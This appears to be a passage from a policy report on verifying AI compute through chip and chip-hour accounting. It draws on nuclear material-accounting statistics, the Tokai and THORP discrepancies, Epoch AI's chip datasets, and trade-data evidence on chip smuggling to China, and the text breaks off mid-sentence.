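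If repetition adds a quarter, the run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ unique operations takes 2.0 × 10²⁵ in total. An auditor who ignores this leaves an honest developer with 0.4 × 10²⁵ operations to explain. If the auditor allows the extra quarter, a developer who avoids repetition can use those operations for something undeclared. A treaty could forbid repetition, but Baker and colleagues say this would make training substantially less efficient. Answering users with a finished model normally involves no repetition, so it needs no allowance.

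A dishonest developer can also declare work it never did, either by reporting a single run of a job several times or by padding its program with useless calculations that it never carries out. Baker and colleagues propose looking for near-identical jobs, inspecting the code and rerunning random pieces of the declared work. They consider padding harder to catch than duplicate reports.

Their remaining method compares each chip's pattern of power use or data traffic with the pattern expected from the declared job. A developer might defeat it by compressing the job into fewer hours without changing the pattern.

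### What meters would have to record

Counting active chip-hours is much easier than counting operations. Baker and colleagues suggest putting an electricity meter on the power supply of each server, since a working chip draws more power than an idle one. The meters would need tamper-evident packaging and probably cameras. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. Measuring each chip separately would be more precise, but might require redesigning the servers.

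With such meters, a cloud could no longer report busy chips as idle. The meters would not identify the customer, though, so the balance needs an entry for each chip with:

- its serial number
- the start and end of every period in which it was sold, used internally, idle or down
- the customer for each period sold, and any further customer to whom that one resold the time
- the electricity reading for the same period

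Balancing rented computing time is fairly straightforward when a customer rents whole machines. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* points out that companies can also train models on managed platforms, where the provider runs the machines for them. The provider may put several customers' jobs on one chip, and would then have to divide each chip-hour into fractions that add up to one.

Much of the equipment for verifying what chips compute does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues list suitable sensors, tamper-proof server enclosures and better utilisation estimates among the things that still need to be developed.

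### Estimates of who uses the chips

Without meters, outsiders have to estimate use from power, spending and company statements. Epoch AI's AI Chip Users explorer, launched in September 2026, gives figures for five developers at the end of 2025. The ranges are Epoch's 90% intervals.

| Developer | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own disclosure of power capacity |
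| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Estimated share of Google's running chips |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A rival's estimate of its power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Estimated share of Meta's running chips |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Company statements about its data centres |

OpenAI's figure is among the better supported. The company disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's new chips matched Nvidia's sales mix and divided the power by what each chip model draws, which gave 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave 1.64 million. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, when they gave 506,000 and 384,000.

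The evidence on Anthropic conflicts more. OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Anthropic may have paid less per chip or added most of its capacity late in the year. Epoch AI puts DeepMind's share of Google's chips at between a third and two thirds, but admits that this involves significant guesswork.

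Epoch AI counts chips as in "use" if they were available to the developer. It does not estimate how often they sat idle, so its figures belong on the capacity side of the chip-hour balance.

It also needed a rule for who uses a chip when a cloud runs a developer's model for the cloud's own customers. It includes those chips in its estimate for Anthropic, which pays for them, but not for OpenAI, which didn't. The choice could change either company's estimate by around 10–25%. In a full balance, the developer and the cloud would have to follow the same rule, or some hours would count twice and others not at all.

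### How much do Chinese companies rent?

In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026), Cassia King, a researcher at IAPS, estimates by subtraction how much computing capacity is available for rent. King starts with roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, the total for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips from 2022 to the end of 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't run clouds leaves about 16 million. Removing the capacity that American frontier developers use at those clouds leaves about 11 million. King then sorts through Epoch AI's "Other" category, which covers Nvidia's customers outside the largest companies, and arrives at about 9 million.

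That is a very loose upper bound, because it includes everything that banks, universities and start-ups elsewhere in the world might be renting. For a lower bound, King adds up the Chinese rentals that journalists have reported and gets 670,000, which would still raise China's computing capacity by about 60%. King thinks the true figure is probably close to that, and cites a simulation by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that gave about 1 million.

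Better arithmetic would not narrow the range much. Epoch AI's interval for DeepMind alone is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents wide, more than twice King's lower bound, so the uncertainty about one American developer could hide all the known Chinese rentals.

Another approach starts from the Chinese side. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count every chip that China has obtained by any means, while its companion article works out how much computing the country's AI models need. The analyst who worked out the need arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, nearly the same as the chip count, without having seen that count. He warned that both figures could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

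In principle, subtracting the chips that Chinese companies own from the computing they need would give the amount they rent. But a 20% error in the 2.8 million would be 560,000, almost as large as King's lower bound. Cloud providers' customer records would be far more precise, if the providers track how much Chinese companies rent at all. King knows of no provider that shares this figure with the public or the US government.

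## When does an imbalance mean that chips are missing?

Real accounts rarely balance exactly. When an auditor finds a gap, someone has to decide whether ordinary errors could have produced it or chips are missing. Nuclear inspectors have made this decision about uranium and plutonium for decades, and chemical engineers make it whenever the flow meters in a plant disagree.

### How nuclear inspectors judge a gap

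Inspectors at the IAEA call the unexplained difference material unaccounted for, or MUF, and calculate it in the same way as the node balance. They also estimate how wrong its four parts are likely to be: the opening stock, the total increases, the total decreases and the closing stock. A plant finds out how much plutonium it has by weighing containers and analysing samples, and every measurement has a standard error, which is roughly the typical size of its mistakes. If the errors in the four figures are independent, the standard error of the gap is:

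σ = √(σ²opening + σ²increases + σ²decreases + σ²closing)

The squares of the standard errors are added even for quantities that are subtracted, because an error in any of them can widen the gap. Suppose each figure has a standard error of 2 kg. The gap then has a standard error of 4 kg, so a gap of 5 kg is unremarkable, but measurement error is very unlikely to explain a gap of 14 kg. If nothing is missing and the errors follow a bell curve, the gap will be within two standard errors of zero about 95% of the time and within three about 99.7% of the time.

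Based on experience with working plants, the IAEA expects a standard error of 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant, 1% at a plant that separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and 25% at a separate store of nuclear waste.

Inspectors also need to know how much missing material would matter. A "significant quantity" is the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The time allowed for detection depends on how long it would take to turn the material into bomb components. The IAEA estimates that this would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

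Accountants at a large plant can meet the IAEA's accuracy standard and still be unable to tell from the books whether a bomb's worth of plutonium is missing. If the plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium between two stock counts, a 1% standard error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

### 206 kilograms at Tokai

In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that its reprocessing plant at Tokai should have extracted 206 kg (about 26 significant quantities) more plutonium than it did.

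*核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), a report by Japan's science ministry (MEXT), explains that the figure came from a mirror comparison. The power stations had used a computer program to calculate how much plutonium their spent fuel contained, while Tokai dissolved the fuel and measured how much reached its input tank. The difference had been building up since Tokai opened in 1977.

The government, the plant's operator and the IAEA eventually traced 147 kg of it:

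- 106 kg had flowed into waste tanks with sludge from the filters, by a route that bypassed the input tank.
- 29 kg had decayed radioactively before the fuel reached the input tank. The plant had allowed for decay only since 1994.
- 12 kg had stuck to the discarded metal tubes that held the fuel.

That left 59 kg, or about 0.9% of the plutonium processed, which the ministry considered reasonable given the measurement and calculation errors. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) puts the total extracted since 1977 at 6.9 tonnes.

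More than half of the original gap was in a pipe that the accounts had left out. Weighing the input tank more precisely would not have found it, just as counting a reseller's warehouse more carefully would not reveal an unrecorded delivery route.

The remaining 59 kg was still more than seven significant quantities. The accounts alone were not enough to show that nobody had taken it, so that conclusion also relied on surveillance and inspections.

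According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the IAEA and Japan agreed in 1996 to sample the waste tanks. In 1998, Japan received results that differed from the operator's figures. The ministry published the final correction in April 2003, 26 years after the plant opened, and said it should have acted faster.

Missing plutonium can also be inside the equipment. *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), an article from the anti-nuclear group WISE, reported that in a separate case at Tokai, about 70 kg had collected as dust in 17 glove boxes on a fuel production line.

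### The leak at THORP

At THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England, a large gap in the accounts came from a real leak. A broken pipe had spilled 83,000 litres of dissolved nuclear fuel onto the floor of a sealed cell, though none of it escaped from the cell. Livens and Bodel, in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, say that the liquid contained 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium. The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) puts the total at about 19 tonnes.

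THORP's accountants compared the material in the fuel they received with the amount they measured after dissolving it. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, gives these dates from the operator's inquiry:

| Date | Gap in the accounts | Response |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | 0.59%, against a normal range of ±0.45% | Staff considered it too small to matter |
| 17 March 2005 | 3% | A second check confirmed it, but staff suspected a calculation error and work continued |
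| 13–14 April 2005 | 3.9% and 9% | Staff asked for a camera inspection |
| 20 April 2005 | – | The inspection found the liquid |

The pipe probably started to crack in July 2004 and broke badly on 15 January 2005. The leak therefore went undiscovered for at least eight months, and the plant kept running for a month after the first clear warning. If a thief had taken the plutonium, those eight months would have been longer than the one to three months the IAEA estimates it takes to turn plutonium in spent fuel into bomb components.

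Some of the delay was unavoidable with that method of accounting. Livens and Bodel say that the final figures could take more than a month after each batch of fuel, and that they were meant to show compliance with non-proliferation commitments, not to detect leaks. But there were other warnings. A sample taken from the cell's sump in August 2004 contained 50 grams of uranium per litre. The laboratory faxed the result because a computer link was down, and nobody entered it in the system until the leak was discovered.

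*The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield* (Burrows, Phillips and Milliken, 2006) describes another missed check. The plant's control system recorded how much liquid left one tank and how much reached the next, and the gap between the two volumes grew. Operators did not routinely look at those records, though the difference would have been noticeable only once the leak was large.

All the staff the inquiry interviewed had believed that a loss this big had to be a paperwork error. Chip auditors could easily make the same assumption about a well-known cloud provider. It would help to decide in advance how large a gap must be before somebody goes to count the chips.

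### Making the figures balance

Chemical plants have hundreds of flow meters whose readings are never quite consistent. Engineers use a method called data reconciliation, which adjusts the readings as little as possible to make the flows balance.

Suppose a node's records show 100,000 chips arriving and shipments of 60,000 and 30,000 leaving, with no change in stock. In thousands, the standard errors are 2 for the arrivals and 1 and 2 for the shipments. The gap is 10, and its standard error is:

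√(2² + 1² + 2²) = 3

The gap is 3.3 times its standard error. If no chips were missing, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur less than once in a thousand audits.

To reconcile the records, call the adjusted flows a, b and c, and minimise:

(a − 100)²/2² + (b − 60)²/1² + (c − 30)²/2², where a = b + c

Dividing by the squared standard errors makes it costlier to change a precise record than a vague one. The solution divides the gap in proportion to those squares, so the three records absorb 4/9, 1/9 and 4/9 of it:

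- a = 100 − 10 × 4/9 ≈ 95.6
- b = 60 + 10 × 1/9 ≈ 61.1
- c = 30 + 10 × 4/9 ≈ 34.4

Apart from rounding, the account now balances. If the original errors were small and random, the new figures are also more accurate. The standard error of the arrivals, for example, falls from 2 to about 1.5.

But if all three records were correct and somebody stole 10,000 chips, reconciliation would replace three true figures with false ones and hide the theft. A customer who received 30,000 chips would appear to have received 34,400.

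Engineers therefore test for large errors, called gross errors, before they adjust anything. They commonly stop if the test value is above about 2. At 3.3, the auditor should not adjust the records until somebody has explained the gap.

One way to find the bad record is to divide each adjustment by its standard error and look for the largest result. In this example, all three results are 3.3, because a single equation cannot show which entry is wrong, or whether all the entries are right and chips are missing.

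A second record of the same shipment would help. If the sender logged 30,000 chips and the customer logged 40,000, also with a standard error of 2,000, the customer's figure would close the gap exactly and the sender's entry would probably be wrong. If the customer also logged 30,000, the average of the two records would be more precise than either. The test value would rise to 3.8, and the auditor could concentrate on the other two entries and on theft.

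### Flows that nobody can infer

Engineers call a record of a flow redundant if they could calculate that flow from the other records. They can use the equations to check only redundant records, because the account will balance whatever number a non-redundant record contains.

An unrecorded flow is observable if the equations allow only one value for it. Often they allow many. In the earlier five-node example, the manufacturer shipped 90,000 chips, the cloud received 70,000, and the server maker sent 18,000 to the reseller and added 2,000 to its stock. Suppose those figures are known, but nobody recorded the three flows between the manufacturer, the server maker and the cloud. All of these answers fit:

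| Manufacturer to server maker | Manufacturer to cloud | Server maker to cloud |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| 70,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| 80,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 |

The three unrecorded flows form a triangle, the same one where, as described earlier, rerouting 1,000 chips left every balance unchanged. The equations can determine every unrecorded flow only if those flows form no closed loop, whatever their directions. A reliable record of any one flow in the triangle would let the equations determine the other two.

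For this rule, everything outside the account counts as one more node. If a reseller keeps no record of its sales to buyers outside the account, those sales and any thefts form a loop, because both run from the reseller to the outside. The auditor can then calculate the total number of chips that left, but not how many of them were stolen.

An unknown stock causes the same problem, because chips going into an uncounted warehouse look just like chips leaving the account.

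### The smallest loss an audit can detect

An auditor who wants few false alarms has to ignore small gaps, and some of those will be real losses. Suppose the auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. On a bell curve, 5% of the area lies more than 1.645 standard errors (σ) above the centre, so the auditor raises the alarm when the gap is larger than 1.645σ.

If L chips are really missing, the bell curve for the gap is centred on L instead of zero. For the gap to exceed the alarm line 95% of the time, L must be another 1.645σ above it:

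L = 1.645σ + 1.645σ ≈ 3.3σ

For the node with a standard error of 3,000 chips, the detection limit is about 9,900. A loss of 4,900 would fall at the alarm line, so the auditor would miss it about half the time.

The IAEA generally sets the false alarm rate lower, at around 1%, because somebody has to investigate each alarm. With 1,000 nodes and no thefts, a 5% rate produces about 50 false alarms per accounting period, and a 1% rate about 10. But the 1% rate also raises the detection limit to about 4.0σ.

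*Detection of Anomalous Reactor Activity Using Antineutrino Count Rate Evolution* (2010) applies the 5% and 95% standards to a detector of antineutrinos, particles that a running reactor emits. The method could detect a loss of 73 kg of plutonium from the core in 90 days, but the IAEA's goal is to detect a loss of 8 kg in the same time. The paper proposes using the method alongside other safeguards, since no IAEA instrument meets the goal alone.

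King started from a world stock of AI chips equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s. If the gap between the books and the count has a standard error of 1% of that stock, or 200,000, the detection limit is about 660,000 H100-equivalents. That happens to be Epoch AI's central estimate of the computing capacity smuggled into China through 2025.

Even that limit assumes very good records. If the books and the count each had an independent standard error of 1%, it would rise to about 930,000.

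The detection limit depends even more on whether errors repeat across sites. Suppose 1,000 data centres hold 20,000 H100-equivalents each, and each site's balance has an independent standard error of 1%, or 200. Most of the errors cancel, leaving a standard error of about 6,300 for the world and a detection limit of about 21,000. But if the error comes from a conversion factor that every site uses, the errors don't cancel and the limit is 660,000 again. The IAEA likewise distinguishes random errors, which average out over many measurements, from systematic errors, which do not. Balancing whole chips of each model separately, as suggested earlier, would remove the conversion error.

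There is no agreed significant quantity for chips. The training run in the previous section used 5.0 million chip-hours, which about 7,000 H100s could supply in a month. A loss of 660,000 would be enough for roughly 95 clusters of that size. To detect the loss of one cluster from a world total, auditors would need a standard error of about 2,100 H100-equivalents, or 0.01% of the stock. They would also have to finish the account within the month to catch the run in progress.

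### Stealing a few at a time

A thief who knows the detection limit can stay below it. The IAEA calls this protracted diversion, as opposed to abrupt diversion, which means taking a large amount at once. At a plant with poor measurements, the thief doesn't need to falsify the books, because the loss can pass as measurement error.

Suppose a node's monthly gap has a standard error of 3,000 chips, and somebody steals 3,000 every month. If the auditor tests each month separately and wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm over the year, the monthly alarm threshold has to be about 7,900 chips. With that threshold, the auditor has about a 47% chance of detecting the theft within the year.

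Adding up the twelve gaps works much better. The total loss is 36,000, but if the errors are independent, the standard error of the total grows only with the square root of the number of months, to about 10,400. The auditor now has about a 97% chance of detecting the theft, with the same 5% risk of a false alarm.

Errors in the stock counts affect the total even less. June's closing count is also July's opening count, so a mistake in it shifts the two months' gaps by equal amounts in opposite directions. But a systematic error, which repeats every month, raises the standard error of the yearly total to 36,000, as large as the theft, and lowers the chance of detection to about 26%.

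An annual total also means waiting until the end of the year. Sequential tests update the evidence after every audit. In Page's test, the auditor keeps a running score:

new score = old score + this month's gap − allowance

If the result is negative, the score returns to zero. The allowance stops small random gaps from accumulating, and auditors often set it at half the monthly loss they most want to catch. Here it is 1,500 chips, and the auditor raises the alarm when the score passes 12,000. A possible sequence, in thousands of chips, is:

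| Month | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.0 |
| 3 | −1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 3 | 10.0 |
| 7 | 5 | **13.5** |

No single gap reaches the monthly alarm line of 7,900, but the score passes 12,000 in the seventh month. With these settings and independent errors, Page's test detects a theft of 3,000 chips a month after about eight months on average and raises a false alarm about once in 28 years.

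Markin and Shipley (1982), in *Timely Detection of Materials Loss*, compare Page's test with the sequential probability ratio test, which calculates after each audit how much better theft explains the gaps than chance does. They judge each test by how quickly it detects a loss and how likely it is to catch an abrupt one. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* notes that no procedure can be both the most sensitive and the fastest, so inspectors have to compare procedures for particular patterns of theft. Burr and Hamada (2013), in *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting*, compare annual and more frequent testing in this way, with both random and systematic errors.

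A patient thief could take only 1,000 chips a month. If the errors are independent, the running total would take about 97 months to reach the 95% detection standard. By then the thief would have about 97,000 chips, and the oldest would be eight years old.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The IAEA applies its statistical test only to bulk plants, where material such as plutonium in solution has to be measured. Finished chips can be counted, so a warehouse with a complete list of serial numbers should follow the stricter rule for countable items, under which any gap needs an explanation, even if it is too small to fail a statistical test.

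Statistics are still useful where the figures are estimates, as with national stocks or wafer yields. A complete list of chips would be better, but governments would have to require one. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes "hardware inventory reports" for data centres, modeled on the itemised lists that nuclear sites send to the IAEA. Krawec rates their feasibility as low for now, because they would need a central body with the power to demand them.

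When the IAEA estimates measurement error, it leaves out plain mistakes, such as copying a number wrongly, but nearly all the errors in chip accounts are mistakes in timing, classification or conversion. These errors don't follow a bell curve. A reseller's books may match perfectly for eleven months and then be off by 4,000 chips because of one misdated shipment.

These mistakes often leave recognisable patterns. If the server maker books a shipment on 30 June and the reseller books it on 2 July, June will show a gap and July will show an equal and opposite one. If a clerk enters H200s as H100s, the shortage of one model will match the surplus of the other. If somebody confuses servers with chips, one figure will be exactly eight times the other, and if somebody confuses chips with dies, it will be exactly twice the other. An ordinary theft leaves a shortage that does not reverse and has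 no matching surplus, although a thief who falsifies records can imitate any of these mistakes.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and give off radiation. A chip in a crate gives off no such signal, so an inspector has no equivalent of a radiation detector for finding a chip that is missing from every list.

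## Do today's public figures on AI chips balance?

Nobody publishes lists of chip serial numbers, so anyone balancing the world account of AI chips has to use estimates. Epoch AI publishes most of these estimates, in separate datasets of components, chip sales, owners and imports. The components used should match the chips made, and the chips sold should match the chips owned.

The component and owner datasets both depend on the sales figures, which are uncertain. You et al. mostly infer sales from revenue. AMD disclosed that its AI chips earned more than $5 billion in revenue in 2024. They assume a price of $10,000 to $15,000 for its main model that year, so $5 billion could mean 333,000 to 500,000 chips. For Huawei, they combine analysts' estimates, which for 2025 range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (SemiAnalysis). The Commerce Department may have counted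 only chips made entirely in China. Unusually, the 2025 annual report of Cambricon, another Chinese designer, gives the number of units it produced and sold, according to Epoch AI, though only for all its products combined.

### Components against chip sales

For each quarter of 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) compares the world's supply of advanced wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory with what the chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon would have needed.

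Supply-side figures are mostly rough estimates inferred from revenue. TSMC earned $8.01 billion from its 3-nanometre process in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 per wafer and estimates that TSMC shipped about 400,000 wafers that quarter. SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000, and its figures for the earlier quarters of 2025 were also lower than Epoch AI's. For packaging, Epoch AI draws a straight line between analysts' year-end estimates of TSMC's capacity. For memory, it estimates the size of the market by dividing a maker's revenue by its market share, and leaves the result in dollars.

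On the demand side, it converts chip sales into components and dates them earlier than the sales. Because of the eight-week packaging lag, it assigns two thirds of the memory in each quarter's chips to the previous quarter.

The balance also has to include chips that Nvidia and AMD have made but not sold. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, including parts and half-finished chips. To estimate the number of chips this represents, Epoch AI assumes that 70–80% of the value was for AI chips and divides by the production cost per chip. When the US restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of stock. Dividing that by production cost gives 600,000–700,000 chips, the same range as separate reports of the number stranded, which suggests that the method works.

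For 2025 as a whole, Epoch AI gets:

| Component | Used by the four designers | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers | 10% | 90% |
| Packaging | 87% | 13% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 90% | 10% |

The wafer figure can't reveal hidden AI chips, because most advanced wafers go into phones, PCs and other products. Packaging and memory are more informative because AI chips use nearly all of both, but the remainder is still large. Ten per cent of the memory market is $3.5 billion, enough for about 1.2 million B200s at $2,900 of memory per chip. The remaining packaging comes to about 84,000 wafers, slightly more than the 81,000 Google used for its TPUs, so a designer as big as Google could account for it.

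Epoch AI calls the leftover "Other". It includes designers that Epoch AI doesn't track, unused capacity, suppliers' stocks, and errors. Because Epoch AI calculates "Other" by subtraction, the account balances whatever the sales figures are, unless the four designers appear to use more than the world produced. Epoch AI ran 10,000 simulations with varying assumptions and found about a 5% chance of this for memory in 2025 and almost none for packaging. So the sales estimates are probably not much too high, but this check can't detect estimates that are too low, because they would only make "Other" bigger.

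Small disagreements also change the leftover a lot. The research firm TrendForce estimated the four designers' shares of the memory market at 68%, 10%, 9% and 8%. Each is within three percentage points of Epoch AI's figure, but together they add up to 95%, which halves the leftover. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the four designers used more than 90% of packaging, assuming that foundries make the wafers 16 weeks before a chip ships instead of ten.

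Sudden changes in the leftover are easier to interpret. "Other" made up about 36% of the memory supply, or $2.65 billion, in the last quarter of 2024, and 15% in the next quarter. US controls on selling this memory to China began at the end of December, and SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to Chinese companies that month. Epoch AI values them at $1.3–1.7 billion, about half or more of the quarter's leftover. At four stacks per chip, they would be enough for 1.75 million Huawei Ascend 910Bs. Huawei made about 400,000 of those chips in 2024, so most of the memory probably went into storage.

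### Chip sales against owners

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides the sales totals among the companies that own the chips. The biggest owners are the "hyperscalers" (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, these five held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Nvidia does not publish how much each customer buys. For most of 2025 it said only that large cloud companies, a group that seems to exclude Meta, accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue. Analysts' estimates for individual companies, mostly from 2024, added up to less. Epoch AI therefore raised some of the estimates until the total fitted, and raised Meta's share from 11% to 13% because Meta's capital spending had grown. This is data reconciliation done by hand, and the company shares now agree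 with Nvidia's statements only because Epoch AI chose them to match.

CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, provides a better test because it discloses more. It reported 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of power capacity at the end of 2024, but during 2025 it reported only power capacity. From these figures, Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave was running 781,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. At typical rental prices and 80% utilisation, the fleet would have earned about $4.93 billion that year, compared with CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

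Roughly a quarter of Nvidia's computing capacity remains after subtracting what the hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI hold, and Epoch AI puts this in "Other" too. Dozens of smaller clouds probably own most of it. Some belongs to research laboratories and to companies such as Tesla, which reported having 120,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia says that projects backed by governments outside the US, which it calls "sovereign AI", made up 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025, but many of these projects belong to the same small clouds. Epoch AI has no complete breakdown of the category. It assumes that smugglers did not get their chips from Nvidia's largest customers, so chips smuggled into China must also be subtracted from "Other".

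"Other" is what remains after subtracting the named owners' chips, so any mistake in the subtraction ends up there. On 15 April 2026, nine days after launching the dataset, Epoch AI corrected such a mistake. It had listed Oracle's Nvidia chips under Oracle without properly subtracting them from "Other". This counted them twice and added about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, to the world total.

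Suppose designers have sold 20 million H100-equivalents and the named owners, including Oracle, hold 15 million. The remainder, listed as "Other", should be 5 million. If someone forgets to subtract Oracle's 1 million, "Other" becomes 6 million and the owners appear to hold 21 million, 1 million more than were sold. Comparing the two totals would catch this mistake. It would not catch one that assigned Oracle's chips to Microsoft, because the total would stay the same.

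The double count was about one and a half times Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025. A government using these totals to look for smuggling could have mistaken this bookkeeping error for all of the smuggled chips.

The delay between sale and installation also makes the figures harder to balance. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave's delay was about three months in early 2025 and about five weeks by the end of the year. The owner figures include most chips from the date Nvidia sells them, but xAI's mainly from the date its data centres start running, so the total mixes chips sold with chips installed.

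### Countries and customs codes

In October 2026, Epoch AI launched a dataset of where chips end up, based on customs records and domestic production figures. In principle, a country's chips are its imports plus its production minus its exports. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself.

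The 72% looks like the hyperscalers' 71%, but it describes where the chips are, not who owns them.

Customs records are useful because Epoch AI doesn't have to infer them from Nvidia's revenue. Their main weakness is how they classify goods. Every traded product has a Harmonized System code. The first six digits are the same worldwide, and countries can add more. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that most international data stop at six digits, where AI equipment shares codes with ordinary electronics. Including the code for laptops, for example, may overstate AI trade.

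Even ten-digit import codes do not isolate AI chips. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, the economist Waugh used a language model to sort US import codes by their relevance to AI. The model picked out 645 codes, including one for refined copper. *Trade in AI-Related Products*, Waugh's paper on the method, finds that such goods made up 23% of US imports in 2025. Including copper makes sense for measuring AI's effect on trade, but an auditor cannot work out the number of chips from the tonnage of copper.

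Looking only at the codes for chips understates imports, because chips that arrive inside phones, cars and servers fall under the codes for those products. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, reasons that if the United States uses a quarter of the world's chips of all kinds and makes a tenth, it must import about 15% of world production. Yet in 2023 the United States recorded chip imports of $40 billion, or 3% of the world's. World totals, by contrast, are too high, because UN data treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate customs areas, so a chip that goes to Hong Kong and then to Shenzhen counts as an export twice.

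All of this assumes that the shipper chose the code honestly. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes servers that the shipper had declared as electric components.

### Servers from Malaysia

A mirror comparison can expose false declarations because the sender and the receiver report to different governments. Juniewicz made such a comparison in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (September 2026). China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

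Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction. Sellers risk penalties under American rules, and in 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits to ship US-origin AI chips. Buyers in China have less reason to hide the servers from Chinese customs.

If the whole $3.2 billion gap were smuggled AI servers, it would amount to 64,000 to 107,000 chips, at $30,000 to $50,000 per chip including its share of the server. That is at least 64,000 H100-equivalents if they were all H100s, and at most about 270,000 if they were all B200s. Even the higher figure is about 40% of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025. The gap is therefore too small to confirm that estimate, though smugglers may also have used other routes.

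Juniewicz describes the records as "consistent with" smuggling, which allows for innocent explanations. The best one is that importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going next. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a dealer in Singapore, who sells it on to China, China records an import from Malaysia, but Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Malaysia makes a lot of servers. TrendForce reports that Supermicro's new plant there began shipping in late 2024 and can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. An auditor could test this explanation by checking whether Singapore and Hong Kong recorded matching shipments to China. Even if they did, the servers might contain banned chips, since a legal customs record does not make the export legal under US rules.

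Transit trade could also open a gap. A container that changes ships in a Malaysian port, or passes through a free-trade zone, may never enter Malaysia's export figures. If China then records Malaysia as the sender, the shipment appears only in China's figures. This explanation requires China to record where goods were last shipped from, while the previous one requires it to record where they were made, so the two can't both explain the same server. If China records where goods were made, Taiwanese servers smuggled through Malaysia should appear as imports from Taiwan, and a comparison with Malaysia's export figures would miss them.

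Valuation and timing are much weaker explanations. Import values, unlike export values, usually include freight and insurance, but adding 10% to Malaysia's $0.6 billion closes only $0.06 billion of the gap. If every shipment took a month to arrive, roughly one month's trade would fall outside the period at each end, and China's imports averaged about $0.16 billion a month.

Classification could explain more of the gap. Malaysian exporters might file incomplete servers as computer parts, honestly or dishonestly, while Chinese importers file them as servers. But filling the gap would take about 260 shipments like the one Malaysia intercepted.

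Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $0.4 billion a year earlier. That was enough equipment for diversion on this scale to be possible. But Malaysia was also building many data centres, and without counting the servers in those data centres, nobody can say how many of the imports stayed.

### Two counts of China's computing power

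The most ambitious public attempt at a balance is the pair of ChinaTalk articles on China's total computing capacity. Aqib Zakaria counted the supply in H100-equivalents:

| Source | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
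| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The range for the total runs roughly from the sum of the four low figures to the sum of the four high ones, which is right only if all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, the range is closer to 2.2–4.0 million.

Nick Corvino, writing for ChinaTalk, started from the work that the chips do. He estimated that chatbots, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses of finished models keep 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. The rest of the calculation is short:

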